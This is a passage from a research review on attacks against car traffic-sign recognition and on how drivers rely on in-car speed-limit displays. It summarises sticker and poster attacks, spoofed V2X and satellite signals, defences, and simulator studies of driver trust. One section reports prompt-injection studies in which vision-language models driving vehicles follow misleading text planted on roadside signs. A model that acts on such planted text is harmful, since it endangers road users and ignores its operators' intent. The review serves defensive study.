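Wang and colleagues applied formulas of this kind to measurements from academic detection software. One attack hid a stop sign in 57% of video frames on average, but in only 10% of frames at a distance of 5 to 10 metres. Its estimated success rate fell to 6.6% when the formulas included memory. Two attacks from the same earlier paper were transferred to unfamiliar software, where the estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for producing a false one.

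The moments are not independent, since a pattern that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19. This correlation makes hiding a sign easier, and producing a false one harder, than the formula implies. In the extreme case, an attack works either throughout the approach or not at all, so memory makes no difference and the probabilities return to 90% and 10%.

Memory also cannot explain every failed attack, because all six attacks on C1 failed even though it did not store signs it had detected. C2 did store them, so in the runs where an attack worked, its camera must have missed the stop sign during the entire slow approach.

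### What the driver can compare

The three cars that recognise speed limits display a new limit when they are about halfway past the sign, rather than when they detect it. The delay makes legal sense because the limit starts at the sign, and showing a higher limit early would encourage drivers to speed up too soon.

It also means the driver never sees the sign ahead and the car's reading of it at the same time. At 35 mph, a driver who reads a sign from 50 metres away has to remember it for about 3 seconds before the display changes. A driver who notices the new number and then looks for the sign is too late, because the sign is already beside or behind the car, and the mirror shows only its blank back.

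A hiding attack leaves the display unchanged, so the driver has no prompt to check. An appearing attack changes the number on the display, but there was no real sign for the driver to remember. The driver will naturally assume they missed one, since the display exists to help drivers who miss signs.

### False signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on their cars, so their finding that false signs are easier to produce came from calculation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an AI image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that sign-reading software mistakes for a sign.

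The team drove two production cars past the posters ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either ahead of the car or off to the side. One car displayed a 5 km/h limit and the other a warning for children crossing. The overall success rate was 97%. The researchers cleared each car's memory between runs so that a success in one run could not carry over to the next.

This fits the prediction that false signs are easier, but the two papers are not directly comparable because they used different cars and methods. They also share two authors. A driver would probably dismiss a limit of 5 km/h, and the filter that Thatcham's engineer wants could remove it. Ma and colleagues also made more believable false signs, for 40 and 60 km/h, but did not test them on the production cars.

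They also asked 121 people to judge the images. Only 21% thought the attack image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. In another experiment, people relied most on the text of a stop sign, while the software relied more on shape and colour. This explains how the software can detect a sign in a poster that a driver sees as a picture. The participants judged still images, so the figures do not show how a driver would interpret the poster while passing it. Only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers who looked at it might find it odd.

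These results weaken Mobileye's argument that a sign that fools the camera would also fool a person, because the cars were fooled in this case and most people were not.

### False wireless messages

Cars that receive signs by radio need a different kind of protection, which the standards already include. A Rochester Institute of Technology presentation (RIT, 2026) describes the American standard for secure messages between vehicles, which uses digital signatures. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the receiver can check where the message came from and whether anyone has changed it. European systems build on the same standard.

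For *V2X Wardriving* (2026), Schuster and Puch of the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC drove around recording real messages from cars and roadside units, including messages that carry sign information. When they turned to testing how cars handle false messages, they found that many message types require a valid certificate, which is hard for outsiders to get. An attacker with a radio but no certificate should therefore have trouble making a car display a false limit.

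A signature proves who sent a message but not that its content is true. In the recorded traffic, Schuster and Puch found a Volkswagen that reported driving at more than 580 km/h against the flow of a motorway, presumably because of a positioning fault. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) make the same point about an authorised sender who lies. They simulated 1,870 vehicles, a fifth of them attackers, with 76 kinds of false message about movement and hazards. All nine groups of attacks changed other cars' speeds, and in one sequence a deceived car then influenced another by truthfully reporting its own new movement. The simulation had message security switched off and included no sign messages, so it shows how errors can spread but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

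An attacker can also falsify the car's position instead of the message. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) sent false satellite signals to real in-car and roadside units. The devices accepted invented journeys at steady speeds of 90, 145 and 200 km/h without detecting the attack. The team did not test sign messages, but a car with a false position could apply the limit from a genuine, correctly signed message on the wrong stretch of road.

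### Signs that mislead vision-language models

Vision-language models can treat words in a picture as instructions, a weakness that ordinary sign readers lack. Security researchers call exploiting this weakness *prompt injection*. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of models that controlled a simulated car, drones and a real robotic vehicle. Their method automatically searches for the wording that works best, and it consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

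*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a model on edited photographs of real streets. In one scene, the model mistook an advertisement for an instruction and chose to turn right. In another, it followed orders to drive forward despite a "Road Closed" sign. The model should have ignored the text in the first scene and obeyed it in the second, so ignoring all text would not fix both errors. With the paper's safeguard, which checks whether text fits the rest of the scene, the model stopped at the closed road.

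None of this work tested an assistant that answers a driver's questions, such as the one Volvo has demonstrated. The closest study is *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies wearable cameras and warns that text planted in the surroundings can mislead the user as well as the model. The driver can usually read the planted text too, which gives some protection, but less when the driver is asking because the sign is in a foreign language or too complicated to take in.

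### Technical defences

Sign memory makes it easier to defend against hiding attacks but harder to defend against false signs. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding only has to let the car detect the real sign once during the approach, while a defence against false signs must never fail.

**Removing suspicious patches.** Ma and colleagues tried three programs that look for tampered areas in the image and remove them. The attack still succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time. The weakest program, at 83%, left 97% of genuine signs detectable. The strongest, at 44%, removed so much of the genuine signs that the software detected only 4% of them. A carmaker could not sell the strongest program, because the car would miss almost every genuine sign in order to guard against a rare attack.

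Nassi and colleagues built a detector for projected and on-screen signs that uses only the car's camera. Four small neural networks analyze the object's light, surface, depth and surroundings, and the system combines their results. In the team's tests, it reached a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. It is designed to detect images made of light, so a printed poster might pass some of its checks.

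**Training the software on harder examples.** Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own software during training so that it learns to resist. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model to train smaller sign readers. The researchers put printed strips on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Correct readings by four networks rose from 6 of 16 to 12 of 16. All the photographs were taken within 5 metres of the sign, a distance a car at 35 mph covers in about 0.3 seconds. The attack was also not adapted to the new defence.

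**Mathematical guarantees.** Some defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Yan and Yin describe *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise, *p*_A the probability of the most common answer and *p*_B that of the runner-up, the answer is safe from any change smaller than

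*R* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, *R* is about 1.16. Now suppose that a strip of black tape covers 20 white pixels in a small image of a sign. Each pixel has three colour values, and all of them fall from 1 to 0, so the size of the change is √60 ≈ 7.7. This is more than six times what the guarantee covers. Smoothing suits faint changes across the whole image better than a dark mark in one place.

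A method called PatchCleanser defends against marks of that kind by covering parts of the image with pairs of masks and checking whether the answer stays the same. At least one pair will cover any tampered patch of limited size, so if all the answers agree, no such patch could have changed the result. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) adapts this to German road signs, with 666 mask combinations per image. A mask over the middle of a sign also covers its symbol, so the researchers train the software to recognise partly covered signs. Speed limits are probably the hardest case, because a mask that hides the tape on a 3 may hide the whole digit, and little else distinguishes 35 from 85.

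**Comparing the sign with a map.** Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that autonomous vehicles would use data such as crowdsourced maps as well as sensing. A map that gives 35 for a street would expose a reading of 85, but the European preference for the sign over the map complicates this check. Roadworks often lower a limit below the one on the map, whereas a sudden rise from 35 to 85 is unlikely to be real. A carmaker could therefore treat only large increases as suspect, which would block the more dangerous kind of false limit and still let the car accept most temporary limits.

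*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) proposes a final check by fixed rules, including limits on acceleration, for AI systems that plan the driving. Such a check could soften a sudden change of speed, but it would not detect a false speed limit that was plausible.

### Malicious cases on public roads

None of these works documents anyone maliciously making a car on a public road show a false sign. In 2020 Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research group, said it was "quite improbable" that attackers would try this before truly autonomous vehicles arrived, according to Claims Journal. An attacker can mislead drivers more simply, for example by stealing a sign or putting up a convincing fake, and these methods also work on people in older cars.

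A real attack could also go unrecorded. Nassi and colleagues note that a projected sign leaves no evidence at the scene. The driver would see a wrong number, like the accidental ones in Thatcham's tests, and would have little reason to suspect tampering. Carmakers need not include wrong displays in their reports to the European authorities, so the attack would not appear there either. An investigator would need the camera image from the moment the car read the sign, or a second car that passed the same spot and showed something else.

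## Simulator studies of drivers given correct signs in the car

A false speed limit on the dashboard is most dangerous to a driver who has stopped reading road signs. Even when the display is always right, researchers can look for dependence on it by checking whether drivers watch the road less or wait for the display before changing speed.

A rough calculation shows how much dependence would cancel out the display's benefit. Suppose a driver misses a share *m* of roadside signs and uses the display only for those, and the display is wrong after a share *e* of limit changes. If the two kinds of error are independent, the driver has the wrong limit after *m* × *e* of changes, compared with *m* without a display. Now suppose the driver looks at signs less because of the display, so the missed share rises to *m*′. The driver is worse off than with no display only if

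*m*′ × *e* > *m*, or *m*′ > *m* ÷ *e*

Suppose drivers miss 10% of signs without a display (*m*), and the display is wrong for 25.7% of signs (*e*), the rate Thatcham's engineers recorded for the MG ZS. A driver would then have to miss more than 39% of signs to be worse off with the display. At the BMW i5's error rate of 9.7%, even a driver who never looked at a sign would do no worse than before. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which makes the BMW look better than it should, because its errors were larger. Still, it suggests that drivers who pay slightly less attention to signs because of the display would make fewer errors overall. Checking this would require measuring how many signs drivers miss with and without a display.

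### A phone that showed each limit before the gantry

Payre and Diels (2022), in *Driving Behaviour and Usability*, tested 20 students and staff of Coventry University in a driving simulator. The route was about 5 miles of motorway where overhead gantries raised or lowered the limit by 10 mph at a time. Everyone drove first with the gantries alone, then with a phone on the centre console that played a sound and showed each gantry's limit for 4 seconds. Ten drivers got this notice 250 m before the gantry and the other ten 500 m before, which at 60 mph is about 9 and 19 seconds ahead.

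The table gives average speeds in km/h over the last 250 m before each gantry.

| New limit at the gantry | 250 m group, no phone | 250 m group, phone | 500 m group, no phone | 500 m group, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 60 mph (97 km/h) | 108.5 | 109.9 | 112.5 | 101.7 |
| Down to 50 mph (80 km/h) | 94.1 | 91.0 | 96.4 | 86.5 |
| Up to 60 mph (97 km/h) | 82.4 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 90.8 |
| Up to 70 mph (113 km/h) | 101.3 | 97.6 | 99.3 | 106.4 |

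The phone made a statistically significant difference at all four gantries when it gave 500 m of notice, but at none of them when it gave 250 m. The longer notice led drivers to slow down earlier for lower limits, but also to speed up earlier for higher ones. In the last 250 m before each rise, they averaged about 10 km/h above the limit still in force.

Payre and Diels find evidence of dependence on the phone at the 70 mph gantry. The 250 m group passed under the gantry at 97.1 km/h with the phone and 104.8 km/h without it. They suggest that drivers with the phone were waiting for it to show the new limit before they accelerated, and they call this complacency.

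The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The phone showed the 70 mph limit about 9 seconds before the gantry, so drivers who were waiting for it should have sped up during those seconds. But drivers with the phone averaged 97.5 km/h over the last 500 m and 97.6 km/h over the last 250 m, and were still at about 97 km/h at the gantry, which is 60 mph, the limit until that point. They may have been obeying that limit, whereas without the phone they sped up as soon as they could see the next sign. Or they may have seen the number on the phone and waited for the gantry to confirm it, which would suggest that they were checking the phone rather than depending on it.

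Payre and Diels also report less steady speeds. In the 250 m group, the standard deviation of speed over the last 250 m rose from 1.7 to 3.7 km/h at the first gantry in the table, from 1.7 to 3.3 at the second and from 1.3 to 4.4 at the third. The increase at the 70 mph gantry was not significant. Payre and Diels suggest that drivers waited for the phone and then had to change speed abruptly.

But waiting should make drivers react later than they would without a phone. Drivers without the phone had barely started to slow down when they reached the two gantries with lower limits, which is why their speed was so steady. The phone prompted drivers to slow down earlier, which made their speed less steady. Nobody touched the brakes in either drive, so the changes in speed can't have been very abrupt.

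The design leaves other explanations open. With ten drivers in a group, one driver going 20 km/h slower than usual lowers the average by 2 km/h. Everyone drove without the phone first, so practice may account for some of the difference. The 500 m group had the same practice and did not slow down at the 70 mph gantry, which counts somewhat against this. The participants also knew the study was about an app for speed limits, and Payre and Diels acknowledge that participants may have driven as they thought the researchers wanted.

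Nobody recorded where the drivers looked. Eye tracking could have shown whether they glanced at the gantries less once they had the phone, a change that would raise *m*′.

Some of the published gantry speeds are also hard to reconcile with the other data. Where the limit rose to 60 mph, the 250 m group without the phone averaged 82 km/h over the last 250 m, with a standard deviation of just over 1 km/h, yet the paper gives their speed at the gantry as almost 100 km/h. The averages in the table are probably more reliable, and at the 70 mph gantry they show a gap of less than 4 km/h, which could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that drivers act on a correct display, but weak evidence that they wait for one.

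### Taking the roadside signs away

Drivers' dependence on an in-car display is easier to study when there are no roadside signs. Road authorities are interested in this setup because replacing signs with in-car displays would save money. Schlicht and Morris (2016), in *Risk Evaluation for In-vehicle Sign Information*, tested it at the University of Minnesota with 40 drivers. The simulated route copied 24 miles of real roads near Minneapolis, with three changes of speed zone, three curves, two school zones and two work zones.

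Each participant drove the route once with ordinary roadside signs and once with a phone that showed the signs silently. On the phone drive, 21 participants also had the roadside signs and 19 had only the phone. Half of each group did the phone drive first, which avoids the Coventry study's problem with the order of drives.

Drivers with both sources averaged 106% of the posted limit, almost the same as with roadside signs alone. With only the phone, the average rose to 124%. In a 35 mph school zone, that is the difference between about 37 and 43 mph. Their speed also varied less within each zone, which Schlicht and Morris take as a sign that they often failed to adjust to the new limit. (Traffic Technology Today reported that speed variability increased, but the study found the reverse.)

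The phone-only drivers also rated their mental workload higher, at 46 out of 100, compared with 39 on their drive with roadside signs. Schlicht and Morris call this increase significant, but the p-value they report is above the usual threshold, so either the claim or the p-value must be wrong. Satisfaction with the system went from positive before the drive to negative after it. Lane-keeping, which the study used to measure distraction, did not change significantly.

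To estimate the safety cost, they combined the simulator speeds with Minnesota traffic data and Australian figures on how often crashes at each speed are fatal. They gave a crash that someone survives a score of +1 and a fatal one −1, so the probability of death is (1 − average score) ÷ 2. For a frontal crash at full driving speed, their scores work out as follows:

- **Roadside signs only:** (1 + 0.37) ÷ 2 ≈ 69%
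- **Phone only:** (1 + 0.65) ÷ 2 ≈ 83%
- **Both:** (1 + 0.21) ÷ 2 ≈ 61%

These figures apply only after a crash, and the model does not estimate how often crashes happen. Its estimated probability of death for pedestrians is close to 100% in every condition, because the traffic data came from roads with limits of 40 mph or more. The improvement with both sources is doubtful, since the drivers' measured speeds were almost the same as with roadside signs alone.

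If anything, the phone-only drivers relied on the display too little, because it was correct and they often failed to follow it. But a driver who has stopped reading roadside signs also has only a small, silent screen to go by. The Minnesota result suggests that such a driver would speed more even if the display were never wrong.

The size of the effect may be particular to this experiment. The drivers also had to press a button whenever they saw certain coloured rectangles beside the road, which drew their eyes away from the phone, and they faced no penalty for speeding. An earlier Minnesota study, *Connected Vehicles Program* (Creaser and Manser, 2012), also found higher speeds in some conditions with in-car signs, but concluded that the benefit of advance notice probably outweighed any distraction.

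The US National Academies' *Principles and Guidance for Presenting Active Traffic Management Information to Drivers* (2021) describes a similar comparison on a simulated motorway near Seattle. Each of 42 drivers passed 20 gantries, half a mile apart, in five conditions. The speed limits appeared only on the phone in one condition, only on the gantries in another, and on both in the other three. In two of those three, the phone also read the limit aloud. The researchers told the drivers to obey the limits and counted speeds up to 5 mph over as compliance.

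| Measure | Roadside signs only | Phone only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed as a share of the limit (Schlicht and Morris) | 106–107% | 124% | 106% |
| Share of driving that complied with the limit (National Academies) | 95.7% | 88.0% | 95.5–97.6% |
| Total time looking at the phone (National Academies) | 14.3 s | 22.0 s | 15.4–17.4 s |

Compliance was lowest with the phone alone, as in Minnesota, although drivers exceeded the limit by only about 1 mph on average. Compliance also varied about twice as much between drivers as it did with gantries alone, so a minority of drivers may account for much of the drop. Adding the phone to the gantries did not significantly change compliance, perhaps because it was already close to 96%.

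Eye-tracking data from 37 of the drivers give some indication of dependence on the phone. The phone was also a navigation screen, so drivers looked at it for 14.3 seconds even when it showed no limits. They looked at it for 7.7 seconds longer than this when it was the only source of limits, and 3.1 seconds longer, or about 40% of that increase, when the gantries also showed the limits and the phone was silent. Drivers with both sources therefore used the phone, but less than when it was their only source. In the survey afterwards, 74% preferred the gantries for speed limits.

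The researchers did not measure how long drivers looked at the gantries, so even this experiment does not show whether the phone made them miss more signs. The phone was not a serious distraction. Glances at it lasted about half a second on average in every condition, well below the 2-second limit in car industry guidelines.

### Help for drivers who miss the sign

An in-car display helps most when the driver has not taken in the real sign, which can happen even when the driver looks at it. In *Do familiarity and expectations change perception*, Martens and Fox had people drive the same simulated route repeatedly, and the drivers' glances at the signs became shorter. On the last drive, the researchers changed a junction so that the driver no longer had priority. The drivers glanced at the new sign, but the researchers found that familiarity with a route may still lead to inadequate responses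 to an unexpected change. An in-car alert that something has changed might help.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Lane-Change Response to Infrastructure Warning About Lane Closure* (2025) suggests that drivers often don't look at a sign. The agency put 96 people in a simulator and warned them of a blocked lane with an overhead sign, a message on the instrument panel, or both. Half of them had a car that could steer and change lanes by itself.

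Only 35 of the 96 drivers looked at the overhead sign in the last 800 feet (244 metres) before it. About a third of the drivers had less reason to look, because their sign was blank and the message appeared only in the car. But even if all 35 were among the other 64 or so, nearly half of that group did not look. Almost all the drivers (94) looked at the instrument panel, but this was counted over a longer stretch of road, and some may have been looking at the speedometer, which is also on the panel.

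The in-car message alone gave no clear benefit over the sign alone. Drivers who received both the message and the sign changed lanes more gradually and steered more steadily than those who received only the sign. They also tended to merge ahead of a group of vehicles, which the Federal Highway Administration considers possibly more aggressive.

The National Academies had found a similar benefit for lane closures in a separate experiment with 44 drivers. Drivers with both the phone and the gantries spent slightly less time in closing lanes than those with gantries alone, a difference the National Academies consider probably too small to matter in practice.

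In-car messages alone can also work better than roadside signs. The Minnesota Department of Transportation (2017) tested warnings about events in work zones and found that drivers kept to their speed and lane better when the warnings came from a phone than from a roadside message board. They also remembered the events better and reported less workload. Both phone versions used sound, whereas the phone in the 2016 study was silent, which may explain why the results differ. The type of message differed too, since a driver has to remember a speed limit for the length of a zone but respond to a hazard warning at only one place.

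Drivers can also slow down earlier. In the Coventry study, drivers with 500 m of notice approached the first lower limit at 101.7 km/h instead of 112.5. If they had needed to stop for stationary traffic beyond the gantry, their braking distance would have been about 18% shorter. This requires the car to have the limit before it reaches the sign, as it could with a wireless message. A car that reads signs with a camera and displays the limit only as it passes cannot give this notice.

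### When the display and the sign always agree

The display was correct in all these experiments. When the display matches the sign, a driver who reads both and a driver who only copies the display choose the same speed, so the speed data cannot distinguish them. Over-reliance could not occur, because the display had no errors that drivers could have caught by checking the road. In the phone-only conditions, there was also no sign to check.

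The drivers' reported trust has the same limitation. Of the 39 people in the Federal Highway Administration's study who noticed the in-car alerts and rated them, 37 trusted them, but they had no reason not to. A driver whose car shows the wrong limit after one change in ten, or one in four, might learn to check it against the signs. Alternatively, months with a mostly correct display might weaken the habit of reading signs. The Coventry drivers used the phone for about 5 minutes and the Minnesota drivers for about 25, which is too short for either effect to develop. Researchers have to make the display disagree with the road to find out whether drivers would notice a wrong limit and which source they would then follow.

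## Simulator studies of drivers given wrong information

Researchers have deliberately misinformed drivers about traffic, hazards and speed limits, but no published experiment appears to have shown drivers one limit on the dashboard and a different one on a visible roadside sign. The existing experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about a wrong displayed limit. They show how drivers lose and regain trust in a system that sometimes makes mistakes, and whether they drive better with it than without it.

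### Traffic reports with planned errors

In *Driver acceptance of unreliable traffic information in familiar and unfamiliar settings*, Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997) asked how accurate traffic information must be for drivers to use it. They tested 48 people aged 18 to 35 in Seattle. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) reports the experiment in full.

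Instead of steering, the participants chose a route on a touch-screen map, one stretch of road at a time, and watched a video of the traffic on each stretch. Before entering a stretch, they had to ask the system whether traffic there was light or heavy. Each trip had seven stretches. The system was always right on the first two trips. On the last two, it was wrong about two of the seven stretches for one group (71% accurate) and about four for the other (43% accurate).

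The researchers measured the harm in money. Each trip began with a possible bonus of $15. Drivers lost between 5 cents and $2.14 for each stretch off the best route, in proportion to the time lost. They also lost half their remaining bonus each time they met heavy traffic, so a first heavy stretch could cost $7.50 and a second $3.75. The total loss, called the *penalty cost*, had a maximum of $13 per trip.

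Penalty costs were much higher when the information was inaccurate, partly because the study was designed so that a driver who believed a false report of light traffic ended up in heavy traffic and was penalized. Drivers also asked the system more questions when it was unreliable, 34.8 on average compared with 27.3. Kantowitz and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the extra answers came from the same source that had misled the drivers. Similarly, a driver who doubts a displayed speed limit learns nothing by looking at the display again and has to find a sign.

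### How trust fell and recovered

After each stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own judgement, both from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the confidence rating from the trust rating. Earlier studies of industrial control rooms had found that operators generally accept automation when they trust it more than themselves, and take over when they don't. A positive score therefore suggests that the driver will accept the system's advice, and a negative score suggests that the driver would rather decide alone.

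The average score stayed positive at 71% accuracy and turned negative at 43%. Trust fell after wrong reports and rose again after correct ones, but it recovered less when errors were more frequent.

The kind of error made little difference to trust. Trust averaged 71.3 when the system reported heavy traffic on a clear road, a harmless error, and 68.8 when it reported a clear road in heavy traffic, a harmful one. The difference was not statistically significant. If the same is true of speed limits, an absurd but harmless limit shown on the dashboard may reduce trust as much as a dangerous one, provided the driver notices both.

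Everyone in this experiment started with two faultless trips, so it does not show what happens when a new car gets its first few limits wrong. It also covered only four trips, and the Federal Highway Administration report recommends repeating it over several days. In one study, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* followed 23 people through five drives. Their trust rose slightly during the early drives, slipped a little between them, and fell in the fifth, when the system failed. The study had no later drives to show whether trust would have recovered.

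### Familiar roads

Two of the four trips were in Seattle, which the participants knew. The other two were in "New City", an invented place with the same road network but a rotated map and video from elsewhere in the region. When the information was fully accurate, drivers lost $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City, although they asked roughly the same number of questions in both. Kantowitz and colleagues suggest that drivers lost more in Seattle because they under-relied on the reports, discounting them in favour of their own picture of the traffic.

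The report also concludes that inaccurate information did more harm in Seattle, but errors raised penalty costs less there than in New City. Kantowitz and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to the $13 maximum, because the average could rise by only $2.66 in Seattle, compared with $4.33 in New City. The maximum may have hidden greater harm in Seattle, but that possibility is not evidence of greater harm.

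The drivers' attitudes are better evidence that familiarity matters. Self-confidence averaged 76.6 in Seattle and 71.7 in New City. Subtracting those averages from a trust rating of 74 gives −2.6 in Seattle and +2.3 in New City, so a driver with the same level of trust could reject the information in one place and accept it in the other. In the experiment, the average difference between trust and self-confidence was negative only in Seattle with inaccurate information.

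Drivers using real equipment behaved similarly. *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice* (1991) describes a trial in Berlin in which drivers often ignored the system's directions on regular journeys, where they thought its routes were poor. They used it much more when driving to new destinations.

A driver on a daily commute probably knows the speed limits and would reject a false one. The display is more likely to mislead on unfamiliar roads, where drivers also need it most. But a driver who feels sure of the limit on a familiar road may be wrong if it has changed. In *Dynamic traffic management on a familiar road*, 24 people drove the same simulated route 19 times over five days. The route included a motorway with electronic speed limits. The study found that drivers can fail to detect a changed limit, though the result depended on how the researchers measured detection. A driver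 who has missed such a change may think a correct display is wrong.

### Spoken prompts in the wrong places

*Got Info?* (Jonsson, Harris and colleagues, 2005) tested a system closer to those in modern cars. Sixty people aged 18 to 25, half of them women, drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals for about 25 minutes. A recorded voice gave 33 prompts, some announcing the speed limit and others warning of hazards.

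One group of 20 heard every prompt at the right moment. A second group heard the same recordings, but the researchers had moved some of them so that 30% were wrong or out of place. These drivers therefore got no warning of some hazards and heard some warnings when there was no hazard. The third group drove without prompts.

The researchers counted accidents, which included collisions and running off the road. They also calculated a bad-driving score, which combined accidents with speeding, traffic-light tickets and crossings of the centre line. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the system had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

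| Comparison | Accidents | Bad driving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% accurate and 70% accurate | Fewer with 100% (*p* < 0.034) | Less with 100% (*p* < 0.020) |
| 100% accurate and no system | Fewer with 100% (*p* < 0.038) | Less with 100% (*p* < 0.036) |
| 70% accurate and no system | No significant difference | No test reported |

Accurate prompts helped, but most or all of the benefit disappeared when three prompts in ten were wrong. The drivers noticed the errors and rated the less accurate system as less authoritative, less qualified and less trustworthy.

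Jonsson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the 70% system helped women, but their statistics do not establish this. The test of whether the system affected men and women differently gave *p* < 0.075, and the follow-up comparison gave *p* < 0.072. The averages were apparently 3.3 accidents for the ten women with the 70% system and 4.2 for the ten with none. With the published standard deviation of 1.2 for both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.0 fewer accidents with the system to 0.2 more. The system may well have helped these women, but the experiment was too small to rule out that it made no difference.

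With three or four accidents in 25 minutes, the route was also far more dangerous than an ordinary drive, so a warning had many more chances to prevent a crash. The paper does not separate wrong speed limits from wrong hazard warnings either, although a late hazard warning can cause a crash within seconds, while a wrong limit acts more slowly, through the speed the driver chooses.

Jonsson, Harris and Nass (2008), in *How accurate must an in-car information system be?*, repeated the design with 100 drivers and accuracies of 100%, 88%, 76% and 64%, plus a group with no system. Driving performance and trust both fell as accuracy fell. They again reported that women benefited in particular and tolerated errors better. Thatcham's engineers found that current cars displayed the correct limit after 74% to 90% of changes, which is within the range tested here.

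### Missed hazards and false alarms

*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) compared the effects of missed warnings and false warnings on 60 drivers aged 20 to 30 in Taiwan. The participants supervised an automated car in a simulator and took control when prompted or when they saw an obstacle the car had missed. Half of them also searched for a letter on a tablet.

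Each participant completed six drives of about 18 minutes, with 15 events per drive. The system made one, three or six errors per drive, so it was right about 93%, 80% or 60% of the events. In three drives all the errors were misses, and in the other three they were all false alarms. The system was always right about the first three and last three events, so that an error at the start or end would not affect trust.

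At the lower levels of reliability, misses damaged trust more than false alarms did. After a miss, drivers were about 0.41 seconds slower to take control at the next event that required it, a delay equal to 8 metres of travel at the simulation's speed limit of 70 km/h. A false alarm made no significant difference to the next response. Correct warnings after several errors raised trust slightly, but trust never returned to the level drivers had reported with the most reliable system.

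Drivers took 0.65 seconds longer to take control when the system missed an obstacle than when it warned of one. For drivers who had the tablet task and the 93% reliable system, the gap was 1.57 seconds, or about 30 metres of travel. Chen and Liu highlight this result, which suggests that drivers may be least prepared for errors when they are rare. But each driver met only about one miss at that level of reliability, so this estimate is less certain than the others.

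A driver who is steering already has their hands on the wheel, so these delays do not apply directly to a speed limit display. The effect on trust may also reverse. A driver can see an obstacle that an automated car misses, but may not notice a speed limit sign that the car misses. Drivers usually notice a false speed warning, so owners may lose trust mainly because of false warnings.

Trust ratings may also fail to predict what drivers do. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, another simulator study of automated driving, participants seemed to follow a robot assistant's instructions too readily, regardless of how reliable the researchers had made it. The instructions came in emergencies, so participants may have felt they had no time to doubt them.

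### How accurate is accurate enough

Several of these papers look for the accuracy below which drivers stop accepting a system. Kantowitz and colleagues recommend accuracy above 71%, though they tested nothing between 43% and 71%. Jonsson and colleagues place the level at which both men and women benefit between 70% and 100%. Chen and Liu cite earlier work in which people considered a system untrustworthy below 70% and trust became stable above 90%.

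The 70% figure recurs partly because researchers chose to test it. The 2005 voice experiment used 70%, and its authors cite the Seattle finding that 71% was acceptable. Neither experiment could detect a threshold at, say, 80%.

Drivers may also accept a system that doesn't make them safer. All three of Thatcham's cars were right after more than 70% of limit changes, so drivers might well tolerate them. But young drivers with a voice system that was right 70% of the time had more accidents than those with the accurate one, and no proven advantage over those with none. The European requirement of 90% isn't directly comparable with these results, because it counts distance and the experiments counted events.

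Another difficulty is that the participants in these experiments usually found out when the system was wrong, because they saw the traffic on the video or an obstacle in the road. A driver can discover that a displayed speed limit is wrong only by seeing a sign or knowing the road. Suppose the display is wrong after 25.7% of speed limit changes, as in Thatcham's MG ZS, and the driver notices a third of the errors. The driver would then know of errors after only 8.6% of changes, so the system would seem about 91% accurate and the driver would come to trust it much more than its real accuracy justifies.

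### Which wrong limits drivers would believe

Drivers can doubt a number that looks wrong for the road without seeing the real sign. In *The effect of speed limit credibility on drivers' speed choice*, Lee, Chong and Goonting (2017) used photographs rather than a simulator to measure how far drivers follow limits that do and do not suit the road. First, 29 Malaysian drivers looked at 35 pictures of roads with the number erased from the speed limit sign, and typed in the speed they considered appropriate. Their answers averaged 83 km/h, while the real limits averaged about 72 km/h.

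The researchers then edited false limits onto the signs and showed the pictures to 109 other drivers in four groups. The limits were about 10% or 50% above or below the speed the first drivers had judged right for each road. The average limits in the table come from the differences the paper reports.

| False limit | Average limit shown | Speed judged appropriate | Change from 83 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
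| 50% lower | 43 km/h | 71.0 km/h | −12.0 km/h |
| 10% lower | 75 km/h | 77.6 km/h | −5.4 km/h |
| 10% higher | 91 km/h | 86.1 km/h | +3.1 km/h |
| 50% higher | 125 km/h | 95.8 km/h | +12.7 km/h |

Only the group shown limits 10% lower chose speeds that did not differ significantly from the number on the sign. The signs still influenced the other three groups. Drivers who saw limits 50% too high judged 95.8 km/h appropriate on roads where others had said 83 km/h. Driving at the higher speed would lengthen the braking distance by about a third.

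Nobody has tested whether a modest error on a dashboard display deceives drivers more than an absurd one, and the results from the photographs only partly support the idea. Drivers moved about 69% of the way towards a limit that was 10% too low, but only about 30% of the way towards one that was 50% too high or too low. In km/h, the absurd limits still shifted the average further because the errors were so much larger, although neither the difference between the two groups with high limits nor the difference between the two groups with low limits was statistically significant.

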